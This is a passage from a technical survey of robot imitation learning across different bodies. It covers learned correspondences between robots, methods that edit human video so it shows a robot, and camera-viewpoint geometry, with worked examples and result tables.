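Researchers usually test whether the reward rises through successful videos that the encoder has not seen. *TimeRewarder* scored highest among several progress rewards on a measure of this kind, and policies trained with it outperformed ones trained on the simulator's detailed reward on nine tasks. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a rising reward shows only that the reward follows the order of events. It can rise just as smoothly even if it does not depend on which task the model is given.

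*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also plays demonstrations backwards to see whether the reward falls. This test is useful for a model with memory, which might have learned that progress rises with time. It adds nothing for a reward like XIRL's, which scores each image separately, because reversing the video just reverses the reward curve.

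For a reward meant to work across bodies, recordings of the learner's own body are more useful, including failures that come close to success. A designer can place the gripper in a few known situations, such as two, four and five pens in the cup, and check that the score rises with the number of pens and is clearly higher for five than for four. During training, the return and the number of completed tasks need separate plots. If the return keeps rising while completions level off, the first video to watch is the highest-scoring failure, because it shows what the policy has learned to maximise.

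## Learning which states and actions correspond without paired examples

A progress reward scores the scene, so the learner must still learn by practice which actions raise the score. A correspondence between states and actions could make that practice unnecessary. If a robot arm had a rule for which of another arm's postures and commands match its own, it could work out what the other arm would do and do the equivalent. Alissandrakis and colleagues wrote such rules by hand, as tables of weights between joints. Later researchers learned them from data, at first with examples of matching moments and then without them.

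### Practice tasks performed at the same pace

*Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) started from tasks that both robots could already do. In one test, a simulated three-link arm and a simulated four-link arm could both reach a target, move a block and insert a peg. The three-link arm could also reach through a narrow opening to press a button, and the four-link arm had to learn this skill from the three-link arm.

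1. The program pairs the two arms' states in the practice tasks by step number, so step 10 of one attempt goes with step 10 of the other. If the arms work at different speeds, dynamic time warping can pair the states again using the features learned so far, and training repeats.
2. Two networks, $\phi_D$ and $\phi_L$, turn each arm's joint angles and speeds into features. Training brings the features of paired states together. Identical features for every state would achieve this perfectly, so two more networks have to rebuild each arm's state from its features.
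3. In the new task, the learner gets the task's own reward plus a term for staying close to the demonstrator's features at the same step:

$$r_t=-\alpha\,\lVert\phi_D(s^D_t)-\phi_L(s^L_t)\rVert$$

The task's own reward depended only on how far the button had moved, so an arm that never touched the button had nothing to learn from. The four-link arm's success rate stayed at zero through 75 rounds of training with that reward alone, but was almost perfect after seven rounds with the extra term. Features learned from all three practice tasks worked better than features learned from any single task.

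The researchers also trained a network to predict the learner's whole state from the demonstrator's, which helped much less. They point out that the states of differently built robots often don't correspond completely, and that shared features can leave out whatever does not match. The method also worked when the arms moved by different mechanisms. An arm that is moved by tendons and senses only their lengths and speeds learned from an arm with a motor at each joint how to pull a block, with reaching as the only practice task.

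These results depended on practice tasks that the two robots performed at similar speeds. Each new task also needed its own reward and more practice.

### When one decision process reduces to another

Kim and colleagues removed the need for paired examples and extra practice. Their method still needs both agents to demonstrate several practice tasks, with their actions recorded, but nobody has to mark which moments match.

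They first defined what a valid correspondence is. Let $f$ map the learner's states to the demonstrator's and $h$ map the learner's actions to the demonstrator's. The theory leaves out randomness, so $P(s,a)$ here stands for the one state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The two maps form a reduction from the learner's decision process to the demonstrator's under three conditions:

- If a learner's state and action map to an optimal choice for the demonstrator, they are an optimal choice for the learner.
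- Every state and action on the demonstrator's optimal paths has at least one counterpart for the learner.
- On those paths, acting and then mapping gives the same state as mapping and then acting:

$$f\big(P_L(s,a)\big)=P_D\big(f(s),h(a)\big)$$

A reduction can map several states to one. Suppose the learner can reach a button with its elbow up or down, while the demonstrator's elbow bends only one way. Both of the learner's postures can map to the demonstrator's single posture, as long as each leads to the button.

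With a reduction, the learner can borrow the demonstrator's optimal policy $\pi_D$. It maps its own state into the demonstrator's domain, looks up the demonstrator's action there, and maps that action back:

$$\hat\pi_L=g\circ\pi_D\circ f$$

The map $g$ returns a learner action that $h$ maps to the demonstrator's action. Kim and colleagues proved that the resulting composite policy is optimal for the learner.

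Two processes are called alignable if either can be reduced to the other. A person has more joints than most robots, but this does not matter if the task needs only the joints the robot has. If the task needs joints that only the person has, there is no valid map and the robot cannot imitate it. For example, a one-armed robot could learn to unscrew the lid of a jar clamped to the table by watching a person who uses only one arm, but not by watching someone who has to hold the jar with the other hand. However, the formal guarantee covers only learners with at least as many good options as the demonstrator. The proof does not apply when several human postures have to merge into one robot posture, because the reduction then runs the other way.

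The map must also hold for the new task, so the practice tasks and the new task must have a reduction in common. More practice tasks rule out more wrong maps. Suppose two arms practise only reaching straight ahead. A map that swaps left and right would fit those demonstrations as well as the correct map. If both arms also practise reaching for a target on the left, the swapped map no longer fits.

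### Training the maps against a classifier

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment (GAMA), trains $f$ and $g$ on the practice tasks.

1. Behavioural cloning gives a policy for the demonstrator in each task, and a network learns to predict the learner's next state from its current state and action.
2. For each recorded learner's state, the program applies the composite policy, predicts what would happen next, and maps the result into the demonstrator's domain.
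3. For each task, a classifier learns to tell these translated transitions from the demonstrator's real ones. The maps train to fool it.
4. The maps also train to make the composite policy choose the actions that the learner took in its own demonstrations.

Steps 3 and 4 are both necessary. Without the classifier, the maps could produce the right actions in practice while pairing states arbitrarily. The learner's own demonstrations tie the maps to behaviour that works on its body. For a new task, the program trains a policy to clone the demonstrator's behaviour and places it between the two maps, with no further practice.

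Kim and colleagues measured the error of the state map in three simulated cases where they knew the correct map. GAMA's error was 0.057 between two pendulums, 0.178 between a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and 0.092 between two views of a two-jointed arm. The best alternative in each case had an error 9 to 56 times as large. Gupta's method, with dynamic time warping to find the pairs, had errors of 2.50, 1.62 and 12.41 in the same three cases. The researchers attribute these errors to the recordings, which started from varied positions and differed in length by up to a factor of two.

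They also tested whether the maps carried over to new tasks. The practice tasks were reaching for various goals. The new tasks were reaching for 12 other goals, placed as far away as possible, pushing a block, and tracing letters. In some tests a two-jointed arm learned from a three-jointed one, and in others it learned from demonstrations seen from a different viewpoint. The translated demonstrations were about as useful to the learner as demonstrations on its own body. In the viewpoint tests, Stadie and colleagues' domain confusion succeeded when the views differed by 30 degrees but failed at 180 degrees. State alignment did better than GAMA, but it practised in the simulator, which GAMA did not.

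Kim and colleagues treat the number of practice tasks needed as a separate measure of performance. GAMA outperformed a policy trained only on the learner's own practice tasks. The theory does not give the number of tasks needed in advance, and they leave the design of a minimal set to future work. A designer therefore has to hold back a few tasks that both agents can do and add practice tasks until the maps work on the held-back tasks.

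The maps can be useful even without an exact reduction. GAMA matched the two joint angles of a three-link snake-like robot to those of two neighbouring joints on a four-link one, and preserved the rhythm of the movement.

### Acting first or translating first

GAMA requires skilled demonstrations from both agents. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) used random movements instead in most of its experiments. The goal was to take a policy trained in one domain and run it in another where the observations, physics or limbs were different.

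Ordinary cycle consistency is too weak for this. If the map sends every state to the one that should come a step later, and the reverse map undoes the shift, each state still returns to where it started. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the movement itself. Their loss turns the third condition for a reduction into an error to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\lVert f(s')-F\big(f(s),\,h(s,a)\big)\big\rVert_1$$

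Here $s'$ is the state that followed action $a$ in the learner's recording, and $F$ is a forward model, a network that predicts the next state in the other domain. The program trains $F$ first, on recordings from that domain, then freezes it. If $F$ could change along with $f$, both could output zero for everything, making the loss zero.

Suppose $f$ must estimate a gripper's position from pictures, and a command has the same effect in both domains. The first picture shows the gripper 20 cm to the right of centre. The arm moves it 5 cm further right, so the second picture shows it at 25 cm.

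| Reading of the pictures | First position | Forward model's prediction | Second position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Doubled | 40 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Mirrored | −20 | −15 | −25 | 10 |
| Shifted by 3 cm | 23 | 28 | 28 | 0 |

The loss detects the doubled and mirrored readings but misses the shift. Zhang and colleagues also train a classifier to tell translated states from real ones. This classifier can detect the shift if the shift produces positions that never occur in the other domain. In their tests on the half-cheetah, training without classifiers gave much worse results.

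The mirrored match is harder to rule out when the action map $h$ must also be learned. If $h$ turns "5 cm right" into "5 cm left", the prediction becomes −25 and the error falls to zero. The classifier cannot detect the mirroring either if random movement covers both sides equally. Zhang and colleagues start $h$ from a guess in which shared joints keep their commands and any extra joint copies its nearest neighbour. This probably steers training away from mirrored matches, but the loss does not exclude them.

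The table gives average returns, or success rates for the reaching arm. When only the physics differed, the baseline was the unchanged policy. In the other rows, the baseline was CycleGAN, a method that translates between two unpaired collections without using the dynamics. The last column gives the score of a policy trained in the learner's own domain, except in the rows on limbs, where it gives the score of the original policy on its original body.

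| What differed | Body | Baseline | Dynamics cycle-consistency | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Half-cheetah | 3,651 | 3,997 | 6,769 |
| Physics | Two-legged walker | 516 | 667 | 816 |
| Physics | Hopper | 1,542 | 1,919 | 2,640 |
| Images instead of states | Half-cheetah | −119 | 1,504 | 3,689 |
| Images instead of states | Reaching arm | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Limbs | Half-cheetah, two legs to three | −43 | 2,471 | 6,270 |
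| Limbs | Swimmer, three segments to four | 14 | 204 | 366 |

The gains were modest for differences in physics. Translation closed 11% of the gap to the reference for the half-cheetah and 50% for the walker, and results varied widely between the five policies tested on each body. These tests also used recordings from a trained policy rather than random movement. The results for images and limbs are stronger evidence, because there the policy was useless without a correspondence that accounted for the dynamics. However, the three-legged cheetah reached only 39% of the two-legged one's score.

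The researchers also collected 11,000 transitions from a real xArm moving at random, and trained a model to estimate the state of a simulated xArm from the video. The average error in the gripper's position was 0.025, compared with 0.18 for CycleGAN. The real and simulated arms had the same shape, so this experiment tested the translation from camera images to states but not a change of body.

### Comparing distances within each domain

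*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL), which takes a single demonstration with its actions and lets the learner practise. It requires no practice tasks or recordings of random movement.

GWIL never measures the distance from a demonstrator's state to a learner's state, which would be meaningless if one is a list of three numbers and the other a list of five. It measures how far apart the moments of the demonstration are from each other, does the same for the learner's attempt, and looks for the matching that makes the two sets of distances agree best. If $x$ and $x'$ are moments of the demonstration (each a state with its action), and $y$ and $y'$ are moments of the attempt, the mismatch is

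$$GW^2=\min_u\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|d_D(x,x')-d_L(y,y')\big|^2\,u_{xy}\,u_{x'y'}$$

The coupling $u$ sets how much of each moment of the demonstration is matched to each moment of the attempt. Every moment has the same total weight, so the learner cannot match its whole attempt to a single moment of the demonstration. After each attempt, the program computes the best coupling and gives each of the learner's moments a reward equal to minus its share of the mismatch. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these rewards to improve the policy, and the learner tries again.

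Fickinger and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator's states and actions can be mapped to the learner's while preserving all distances, rewards, dynamics and starting states, then the policy with the smallest mismatch is isometric to an optimal one. This means that the distances between its moments are the same as for an optimal policy. The policy itself is guaranteed to be optimal only if every policy with those distances is equally good.

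The first test met that condition. A point learned to cross a maze from a demonstration in the maze's mirror image, and no bad route through the maze had the same distances. In the second test, a pole on a cart learned to swing upright from a pendulum, even though their states have different numbers of entries and no exact isometry exists between them. In the third, a two-legged walker learned from a running cheetah, and it ran forwards or backwards depending on the random seed.

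### Why symmetry leaves the match undetermined

To see why the backward runs happen, suppose the demonstrator and the learner each visit the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Each point has a weight of one third.

| Match | Pairs (demonstrator's point to learner's) | Mismatch $GW^2$ would assign |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 to 0, 1 to 1, 2 to 2 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 2 | 0.44 |
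| Half forward, half reversed | 0 and 2 each split between 0 and 2 | 0.89 |

Neighbouring points are still 1 apart and the end points 2 apart when the line is reversed. The forward and reversed matches therefore both have zero mismatch, while a mixture of the two has a higher mismatch. An algorithm that minimises the mismatch will return one of the two matches, and which one may depend on chance.

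GWIL ignores the order of events. Using that order can prevent a reversed matching of two recordings, but it cannot determine which way the learner should run. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods that match moments only if their step numbers are close. If the learner visits 0, 1 and 2 in that order, such a rule excludes the reversed match. But a learner that visits 2, 1 and 0 can then match the demonstration perfectly, step by step. The walker has the same problem, because its distance from the start grows at the same rate in either direction.

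Determining the direction requires outside information. Zhu and colleagues mention methods that use a few known matching pairs, or anchors. In the example, one anchor at either end of the line is enough, but an anchor at the midpoint is useless because the midpoint matches itself in both directions. A designer should therefore choose anchors from situations that look different when mirrored, such as an arm reaching to one side.

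A small amount of task reward can also help. In another of Fickinger and colleagues' maze experiments, the learner received an additional reward for reaching the end. It then did about as well as a learner with a demonstration from its own maze, while the same algorithm learned nothing useful from the end reward alone. When no such reward is available, the researchers suggest running GWIL with several seeds, but someone must then recognise the right policy.

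Chu and colleagues use a demonstration on the learner's own body instead. Their algorithm, AdaptDICE, starts with estimates of the long-run value of each of the demonstrator's actions. It learns maps from the learner's states and actions to the demonstrator's that keep these estimates consistent on the learner's recordings. Consistency means that the value at one moment should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next. The reward comes from a classifier that separates the learner's good demonstration from its other attempts. The learner then clones the most valuable actions in its own recordings, combining value estimates from both domains and giving more weight to whichever seems more accurate.

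With one good demonstration and 60 to 101 other attempts, mostly random, AdaptDICE scored 2,290 with a simulated hopper, compared with 10 for GWIL. When a robot arm learned to lift a block from a different model of arm's demonstrations, AdaptDICE scored 38.5 and GWIL scored 0.01. Chu and colleagues suggest that GWIL failed because it can recover a policy only up to an isometry (a transformation that preserves distances). However, they had adapted GWIL to learn from fixed recordings. The original version collects new attempts as it improves, so these results provide little evidence of how well it would perform.

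The demonstrator's data did not always help AdaptDICE either. A version that used only the learner's own recordings scored slightly higher with the hopper and the four-legged ant. But adding the demonstrator's data raised the score from 11.9 to 38.5 for lifting a block and from 58 to 140 for opening a door. A designer who has a few demonstrations on the learner's body should first train on those alone, to check whether the demonstrator's data adds anything.

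*TERRA* (2026) instead uses the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy to bound how accurate any map between two domains can be. It counts two choices as far apart if they lead to different states or earn different rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, the error of every map is at least half the discrepancy between the domains, so a large discrepancy is a reason not to look for a map at all. A learned map can still be wrong when the discrepancy is small, since the reversed match above also has a mismatch of zero.

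### What each method needs

The methods save on different things, so the choice depends on what a designer can record and whether the learner can safely practise.

| Method | Data from the demonstrator | Data from the learner | Practice on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features | States in the practice tasks and the new task | States in the same practice tasks, at a similar pace | Yes, with a task reward |
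| GAMA | States and actions in the practice tasks and the new task | States and actions in the same practice tasks | No |
| Dynamics cycle-consistency | Recorded movement with actions, and a trained policy | Recorded movement with actions | No |
| GWIL | One demonstration with actions | None | Yes |
| AdaptDICE | Many good and bad attempts with actions | At least one good demonstration and other attempts | No |

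Dynamics cycle-consistency is the natural choice for two robots that can both move about safely but share no skills, while GAMA suits robots that already share several. GWIL is most useful with a simulator, where backward runs do no harm and someone can discard them.

All these methods except invariant features use the demonstrator's recorded actions, which a video of a person does not contain. Several systems from 2026 work around this with latent actions, short codes that a network infers from the change between two consecutive images. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) learns one set of codes from human, simulated and robot video, without paired recordings or common action labels. It relies on the motion, contact and geometry that the videos have in common. Where reliable records of human or robot movement exist, it also converts them into a shared physical format.

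Other recent systems have gone back to using some pairs. *HARP-VLA* (2026) matches human and robot videos with dynamic time warping and trains its model to predict one from the other. It also trains on unpaired videos for variety, but the model only learns to predict each of these from itself. *BATCH* requires human and robot recordings of the same task, but the frames don't have to match because it trains with a form of cycle consistency.

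*UMI-Bridge* (2026) tests how much training on paired clips helps a model that learns from first-person human video and handheld gripper recordings. With this training, the correct match from the other source was among the model's five closest candidates for 44.8% of clips. Without it, this fell to 32.8%, although the model still used one shared network and the gripper's recorded actions, and its action prediction on the gripper recordings improved slightly. Checking only action prediction within one domain can therefore miss a decline in correspondence between domains.

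A more direct way to test a learned map is to try it on a few poses whose correct matches are known. These should include asymmetrical poses, because a mirrored map can look perfect on symmetrical ones. Training the map several times can also show whether the data determine the match. If some runs place the gripper on the left and others on the right, the data are not enough, and the designer needs to add an anchor, a practice task or a demonstration on the learner's own body.

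## Editing human video so that it shows a robot

A designer can also apply a correspondence between human and robot bodies directly to the video. If a program turns a video of a hand into a video of a gripper doing the same task, the learner can use ordinary imitation, which requires demonstrations on its own body. One method is to train a network to translate whole images. The other is to cut the person out of each frame and draw in a computer model of the robot.

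### Translating whole images

Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, took the first route with CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. One network, $G$, turns human images $x$ into robot images, and another, $F$, turns robot images $y$ into human ones. Each tries to fool a classifier that separates real images from translated ones. Both also train for cycle consistency, by reducing the loss

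$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-F(G(x))\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert y-G(F(y))\rVert_1\big]$$

The rest of the procedure turns the translated images into a reward.

1. The researchers film people doing the task and moving about aimlessly. They also film the robot moving at random, and now and then hand it a cup or open a drawer so that its images cover the same situations.
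2. CycleGAN trains on these images and translates the demonstrations.
3. A person marks the frame at which each stage of the task ends. For each stage, a classifier learns to distinguish the translated versions of these frames from all other robot images.
4. The robot practises one stage at a time, with the logarithm of the classifier's output as its reward. When the output passes 0.8, a person confirms or rejects the success with a key press. After a failure, the robot tries to return to the end of the previous stage and starts again.

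A real robot arm learned to operate a coffee machine from 30 human demonstrations, about three hours of robot time and 131 key presses. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, but success only required getting within 5 cm above the button, because a pre-programmed motion could then press it. The arm also took a cup out of a closed drawer in 7 of 10 trials. Behavioural cloning from demonstrations on the robot itself succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the coffee machine and 4 of 10 with the cup.

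The translations had visible faults, such as a gripper in the wrong place and a deformed cup. When the robot learned from whole translated videos instead of the marked frames, it never finished either task. Smith and colleagues partly blame the faults, but the algorithm in that test also never finished the tasks when it was given real robot demonstrations, so bad translation cannot be the only cause. AVID depends less on any one image, and each supposed success that a person rejects becomes a new negative example for the classifier.

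CycleGAN assumes that every human image has exactly one robot counterpart. This assumption fails for an image of a hand holding five pens if the robot's gripper can hold only one pen.

Newer translators can learn from matched human and robot clips. *RoboEdit* (Guo, Dou and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 174,547 such clips, made by drawing in robots. Translation took about 8 minutes, compared with 20 for the full drawing process. Simulated controllers that followed the hand motion recovered from the translated videos succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for motion from the slower process. *Wh0* (2026) uses a general image editor to make the hand look like a robot's in selected frames, but keeps the human pose. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid's grasping policy on translated videos. The policy had lower prediction errors than one from a method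 that aligns human and robot data during training, though a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a successful grasp.

### Removing the person and drawing in a robot

In *Phantom*, Lepert, Fang and Bohg (2025) trained policies for real robots without any robot data. They filmed people with a camera that also measures depth, and asked them to grasp things only between thumb and index finger, as a two-jaw gripper would. Their program turned each frame into a robot image and an action.

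1. **Estimate the hand pose.** A network called HaMeR predicts the hand's shape and 21 landmarks on it. It judges shape well but distance badly, so the program shifts and rotates the predicted hand until it fits the depth measurements. It also limits how the ends of the thumb and index finger can bend, because HaMeR tends to predict impossible joints when an object hides them.
2. **Convert it to a gripper pose.** The gripper's position is the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and its opening is the distance between them. Its orientation comes from a plane through the landmarks of both fingers and a line along the thumb. If the two tips are at (40, 10, 50) and (44, 13, 50), in centimetres, the gripper goes to (42, 11.5, 50) and opens 5 cm.
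3. **Label the action.** The action for each frame is the gripper pose in the next frame, converted from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. The program changes the smallest 20% of openings in each demonstration to "fully closed", so that the gripper doesn't let things slip.
4. **Remove the arm.** One network finds the pixels that belong to the arm, and another fills them with plausible background. This filling-in is called inpainting.
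5. **Draw the robot.** A simulator renders the robot in the converted pose, from the position of the real camera. If $R$ is this picture and $B$ the inpainted background, the new image is

$$\tilde I=M\odot R+(1-M)\odot B$$

   where the mask $M$ is 1 for pixels in which the robot is the nearest thing to the camera, and 0 elsewhere. A gripper behind a box therefore stays hidden.
6. **Train the policy.** A diffusion policy learns to predict the actions from the edited images.
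7. **Match the robot's own images.** When the real robot runs, the program draws the same virtual robot over it in every camera image. The policy then never encounters the small differences in colour and texture between the real robot and the rendered one.

The demonstration camera has to be in roughly the same position as the robot's camera. Generating a first-person view from an outside one is a separate problem.

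### Inpainting, masking or a drawn line

Lepert and colleagues compared their approach with two simpler edits. Masking blacks out the human arm instead of inpainting it, but still draws the robot on top. At run time, another network has to add a black arm shape to the robot's images so that they match the training images. The other edit blacks out the human arm and draws a red line along it, then does the same to the robot's arm at run time. The table gives success rates over 25 trials, after training on roughly 270 to 310 human demonstrations per task.

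| Task | Inpainting and robot | Masking and robot | Red line | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a book in a container | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Tie a rope around a cleat | 64% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn a box onto another face | 72% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least one of six pieces | 80% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up at least five of six pieces | 40% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

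Inpainting and masking did about equally well overall, but masking made each run take 73% longer because of the extra network. In another test, in a lounge that did not appear in the training videos, a sweeping policy succeeded 84% of the time when the background was inpainted well, 76% when crude inpainting left visible smears, and 60% when the training images had a black patch that the run-time images lacked. All three versions included the drawn robot, which seems to matter much more than a clean background.

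The red line comes from EgoMimic, which also trains on robot data and uses a robot whose arms are positioned much like a person's. The zeros show that a line is not enough without those advantages, but it could still help a system that has them.

The researchers also measured how much precision the conversion loses. On a sweeping task in a single scene, 100 demonstrations by remote control gave 88% success, and 100 edited human demonstrations gave 64%. With 300 edited human demonstrations, success rose to 84%. The difference at 100 demonstrations was not statistically significant with only 25 trials per policy, but an edited demonstration is plausibly worth less than one given by remote control.

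Human demonstrations are easier to collect in many different places than robot demonstrations. A policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations from one scene failed every time in a new scene. Adding 950 edited human videos from varied scenes to the training data raised its success rate in the new scene to 80%.

### Video that nobody recorded for a robot

Phantom's demonstrators pinched objects in front of a fixed depth camera. *Masquerade* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) applied the same kind of editing to 675,000 frames of people cooking and cleaning in their own kitchens, filmed by cameras on their heads. These videos have no depth measurements, so the program cannot place the hand reliably in three dimensions or tell which parts of the drawn robot an object should hide.

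The researchers dealt with this by taking two-dimensional points from the videos instead of three-dimensional actions. They trained an image encoder to predict where in the picture the robot's grippers would appear over the next several frames. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, the program first converts the later points into the view of the current frame, and discards frames in which the camera moved more than 5 cm or 0.5 radians in one step.

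The encoder then trained together with a policy on 50 real demonstrations of each task. During this co-training, the loss combined both sources:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}}(\text{edited video})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(\text{robot demonstrations})$$

with $\lambda=10$. On three two-armed kitchen tasks, each in three unfamiliar scenes, the policies scored 74% on average and the competing image encoders 12%. The scores include partial credit, with a third of the total for each step of a task.

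Both parts of the method were necessary. When the researchers used the same videos without drawing in the robot, performance fell steeply in the unfamiliar scene they tested. When they pretrained on the edited video but left it out of the second stage, success at stacking pots fell from 68% to 2%, apparently because training on the robot data alone erased what the encoder had learned. Success was 26% with a tenth of the edited video in the second stage and 47% with half of it.

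### Correcting contact, depth order and object motion

The kitchen edits were often physically wrong. A gripper might close beside the knife handle the person had held, or appear in front of a board that should have partly hidden it. Cheng, He and Zhu (2026) corrected these two errors separately in *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions*.

Their program predicts which points on the surface of the hand touch the object. It averages the contact points on the thumb, then averages those on the other fingers whose surfaces face the thumb, and places the gripper's jaws at these two positions. A network then estimates the depth of the inpainted scene, and the program hides any part of the gripper that lies behind something in it. If the program used the original frame's depth instead, the human hand would hide the gripper too.

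The researchers kept Masquerade's training method and human videos and changed only the editing. The table gives average success on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs per task in a familiar scene and 100 with irrelevant objects added.

| Training data | Familiar scene | Added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 42% | 17% |
| With Masquerade's edits | 66% | 24% |
| With depth order corrected | 71% | 30% |
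| With contact corrected | 66% | 36% |
| With both corrected | 68% | 46% |

When objects were added to the scene, removing the contact correction lowered success by about 16 percentage points, and removing the depth correction lowered it by 10. Neither removal made much difference in the familiar scene. This makes sense because the edited videos trained only the image encoder, while the grasping commands came from robot demonstrations. With a second type of encoder, the new edits again beat Masquerade's, 59% to 44%, when objects were added, but success at shaking a bottle fell from 36% to 21%. On a real robot, the new edits gave 8 successes in 10 at picking up a sponge among other objects, compared with 7 for Masquerade's edits and 5 for robot data alone.

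Both errors are harder to avoid when the robot hand has several fingers. *DexStitch* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) first copies the directions from the wrist to the fingertips, then moves the robot's fingertips onto the points that the person touched. It also uses contact to decide what to draw in front. It assumes that the thumb is in front of the object and draws the object over any other fingers that touch it. This rule needs no depth camera or model of the object, but it is wrong for pinches and for grasps from above.

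Choi and colleagues show that the corrected images look more like real grasps, but they measured how much the converted data as a whole improves a policy, not how much the correction contributes. In sequences of four household tasks, the robot completed 77.5% after learning from 240 converted human recordings and 32 robot demonstrations. It completed 35% without the human data and 5% without the robot data.

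The object's motion can also be wrong. Most editors keep the object's original pixels, so it moves exactly as it did in the person's hand. If the robot has to hold it at another angle, the video doesn't match the robot's recorded movement. *EgoMatrix* (Wang, Shao et al., 2026) avoids this by removing the object as well. It reconstructs the hand and object in three dimensions, trains a simulated robot to repeat the task, and renders both the robot and the object from the same successful run.

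This produced a successful simulated run for 34 of 62 demonstrations, compared with 9 for the best alternative. The success criterion was fairly loose on the public datasets, where the object could be up to 10 cm and about 57 degrees from its demonstrated pose. These counts measure how often the movement transferred. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested whether their more consistent images lead to better policies.

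### What editing cannot repair

A convincing picture can still come with a bad action. The three main causes show up differently.

| Error | In the edited images | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong force | Usually nothing, since a light touch and a firm grip look alike | The object slips or turns after the grasp |
| A grasp the gripper cannot make | The gripper misses the touched points or cuts into the object | It hits something or fails to hold the object |
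| Wrong hand pose | The gripper floats beside the object or sinks into it | It closes in the wrong place |

Force is a problem because video records the positions of the fingers but not the commands that would put a robot's fingers there. A robot finger commanded to move to the surface of a bottle can stop there without pressing on it. Phantom avoids this problem for a two-jaw gripper by closing it fully, but a hand with many joints has no equally simple rule.

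*EgoEngine* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Phantom's editing on such a hand. Phantom succeeded in 5% of trials at putting a cube in a drawer and in none at three other tasks, mostly because of bad grasping poses. EgoEngine's own system first replays the converted motion in a simulator. If the object does not follow its path from the video, the system searches for better commands nearby, and if that fails, it uses reinforcement learning to correct them. Simple replay worked for 17% of demonstrations in one dataset and 10% in another, while the corrected motions worked for 83% and 90%.

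Policies trained on the corrected demonstrations, without any robot demonstrations, succeeded in 35% to 70% of trials on the real robot, depending on the task. Correcting only the actions gave an average success rate of 43%, and editing the images as well raised it to 51%. Editing only the images produced just a few successes, all with the drawer. For this hand, the arm's appearance mattered less than the difference in actions, which fits with other systems that train on human and robot data together without editing the images.

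No choice of commands will help if the gripper cannot make the grasp. Phantom works only if the robot can use the person's strategy, and even then the robot's bulkier arm may hit something that the human hand avoided. An edited video of the five-pen scoop would show the pens rising together around a gripper that could not hold them. Guo and colleagues screen for some of these errors automatically. They adjust the robot's fingers so that the fingers sink an average of 2.7 mm into objects instead of 12.2 mm, then discard clips that still have too much overlap or too many missed contacts.

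Errors in the hand pose are harder to spot because the drawn gripper and the action label come from the same estimate, so they agree. With an ordinary camera, a hand at 50 cm looks the same as one that is 10% larger at 55 cm. If the program mistakes the first for the second, the gripper appears in about the right part of the picture, but every position label is 5 cm too far away. A policy trained on these labels will reach past the object. Depth measurements correct much of this error in Phantom, and Masquerade avoids it by using only positions in the picture.

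A demonstration can fail on the robot even when the hand is reconstructed accurately, if the hand's position relative to the object is wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the first reconstruction had an average joint error of 22 mm, lower than any competing method's, but only 5% of its demonstrations transferred to the robot. Refining the contact between hand and object raised this to 49%, although the joint error rose to 23 mm. Before training on edited video, a designer should therefore replay a sample of the action labels, in simulation or on the robot, and check whether the object moves as it did in the original video.

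## Using outside video for a learner that sees from its own body

Drawing a robot into a video changes the actor but not the viewpoint. Phantom worked only because the demonstration camera was roughly where the robot's camera would be. Most how-to videos show the actor from outside, but many robots see from a camera on the head or wrist.

An outside camera usually stays still and shows the whole body and the room, but the hands take up little of the picture. A worn camera shows the hands and nearby objects in close-up, but it moves with every turn of the head, which blurs the picture. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* that this movement also makes objects leave the frame and come back. The hands often hide the object they are holding from a worn camera, while the object may hide the fingers from a camera across the table.

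### What geometry can and cannot recover

Suppose an outside camera and a person's head camera face each other across a table, 200 cm apart and at the same height. Let $p_D=(X,Y,Z)$ be a point's position relative to the outside camera, in centimetres to the right, up and forward. Its position relative to the worn camera, and its place in the worn camera's image, are

$$p_L=Rp_D+t,\qquad (u,v)=\left(\frac{X_L}{Z_L},\frac{Y_L}{Z_L}\right)$$

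where $R$ is the rotation between the cameras and $t$ the shift. Here this works out as $p_L=(-X,\,Y,\,200-Z)$. A pen tip at (10, 0, 150) appears at 10/150, or about 0.07, in the outside image, just right of centre. In the worn image it appears at −10/50, or −0.2, which is left of centre and three times as far out.

The calculation needs the depth because a pen tip at (8, 0, 120) would appear at the same spot in the outside image but at −0.1 in the worn camera's image. A depth camera can supply the depth. If the head moves, $R$ and $t$ also change from frame to frame.

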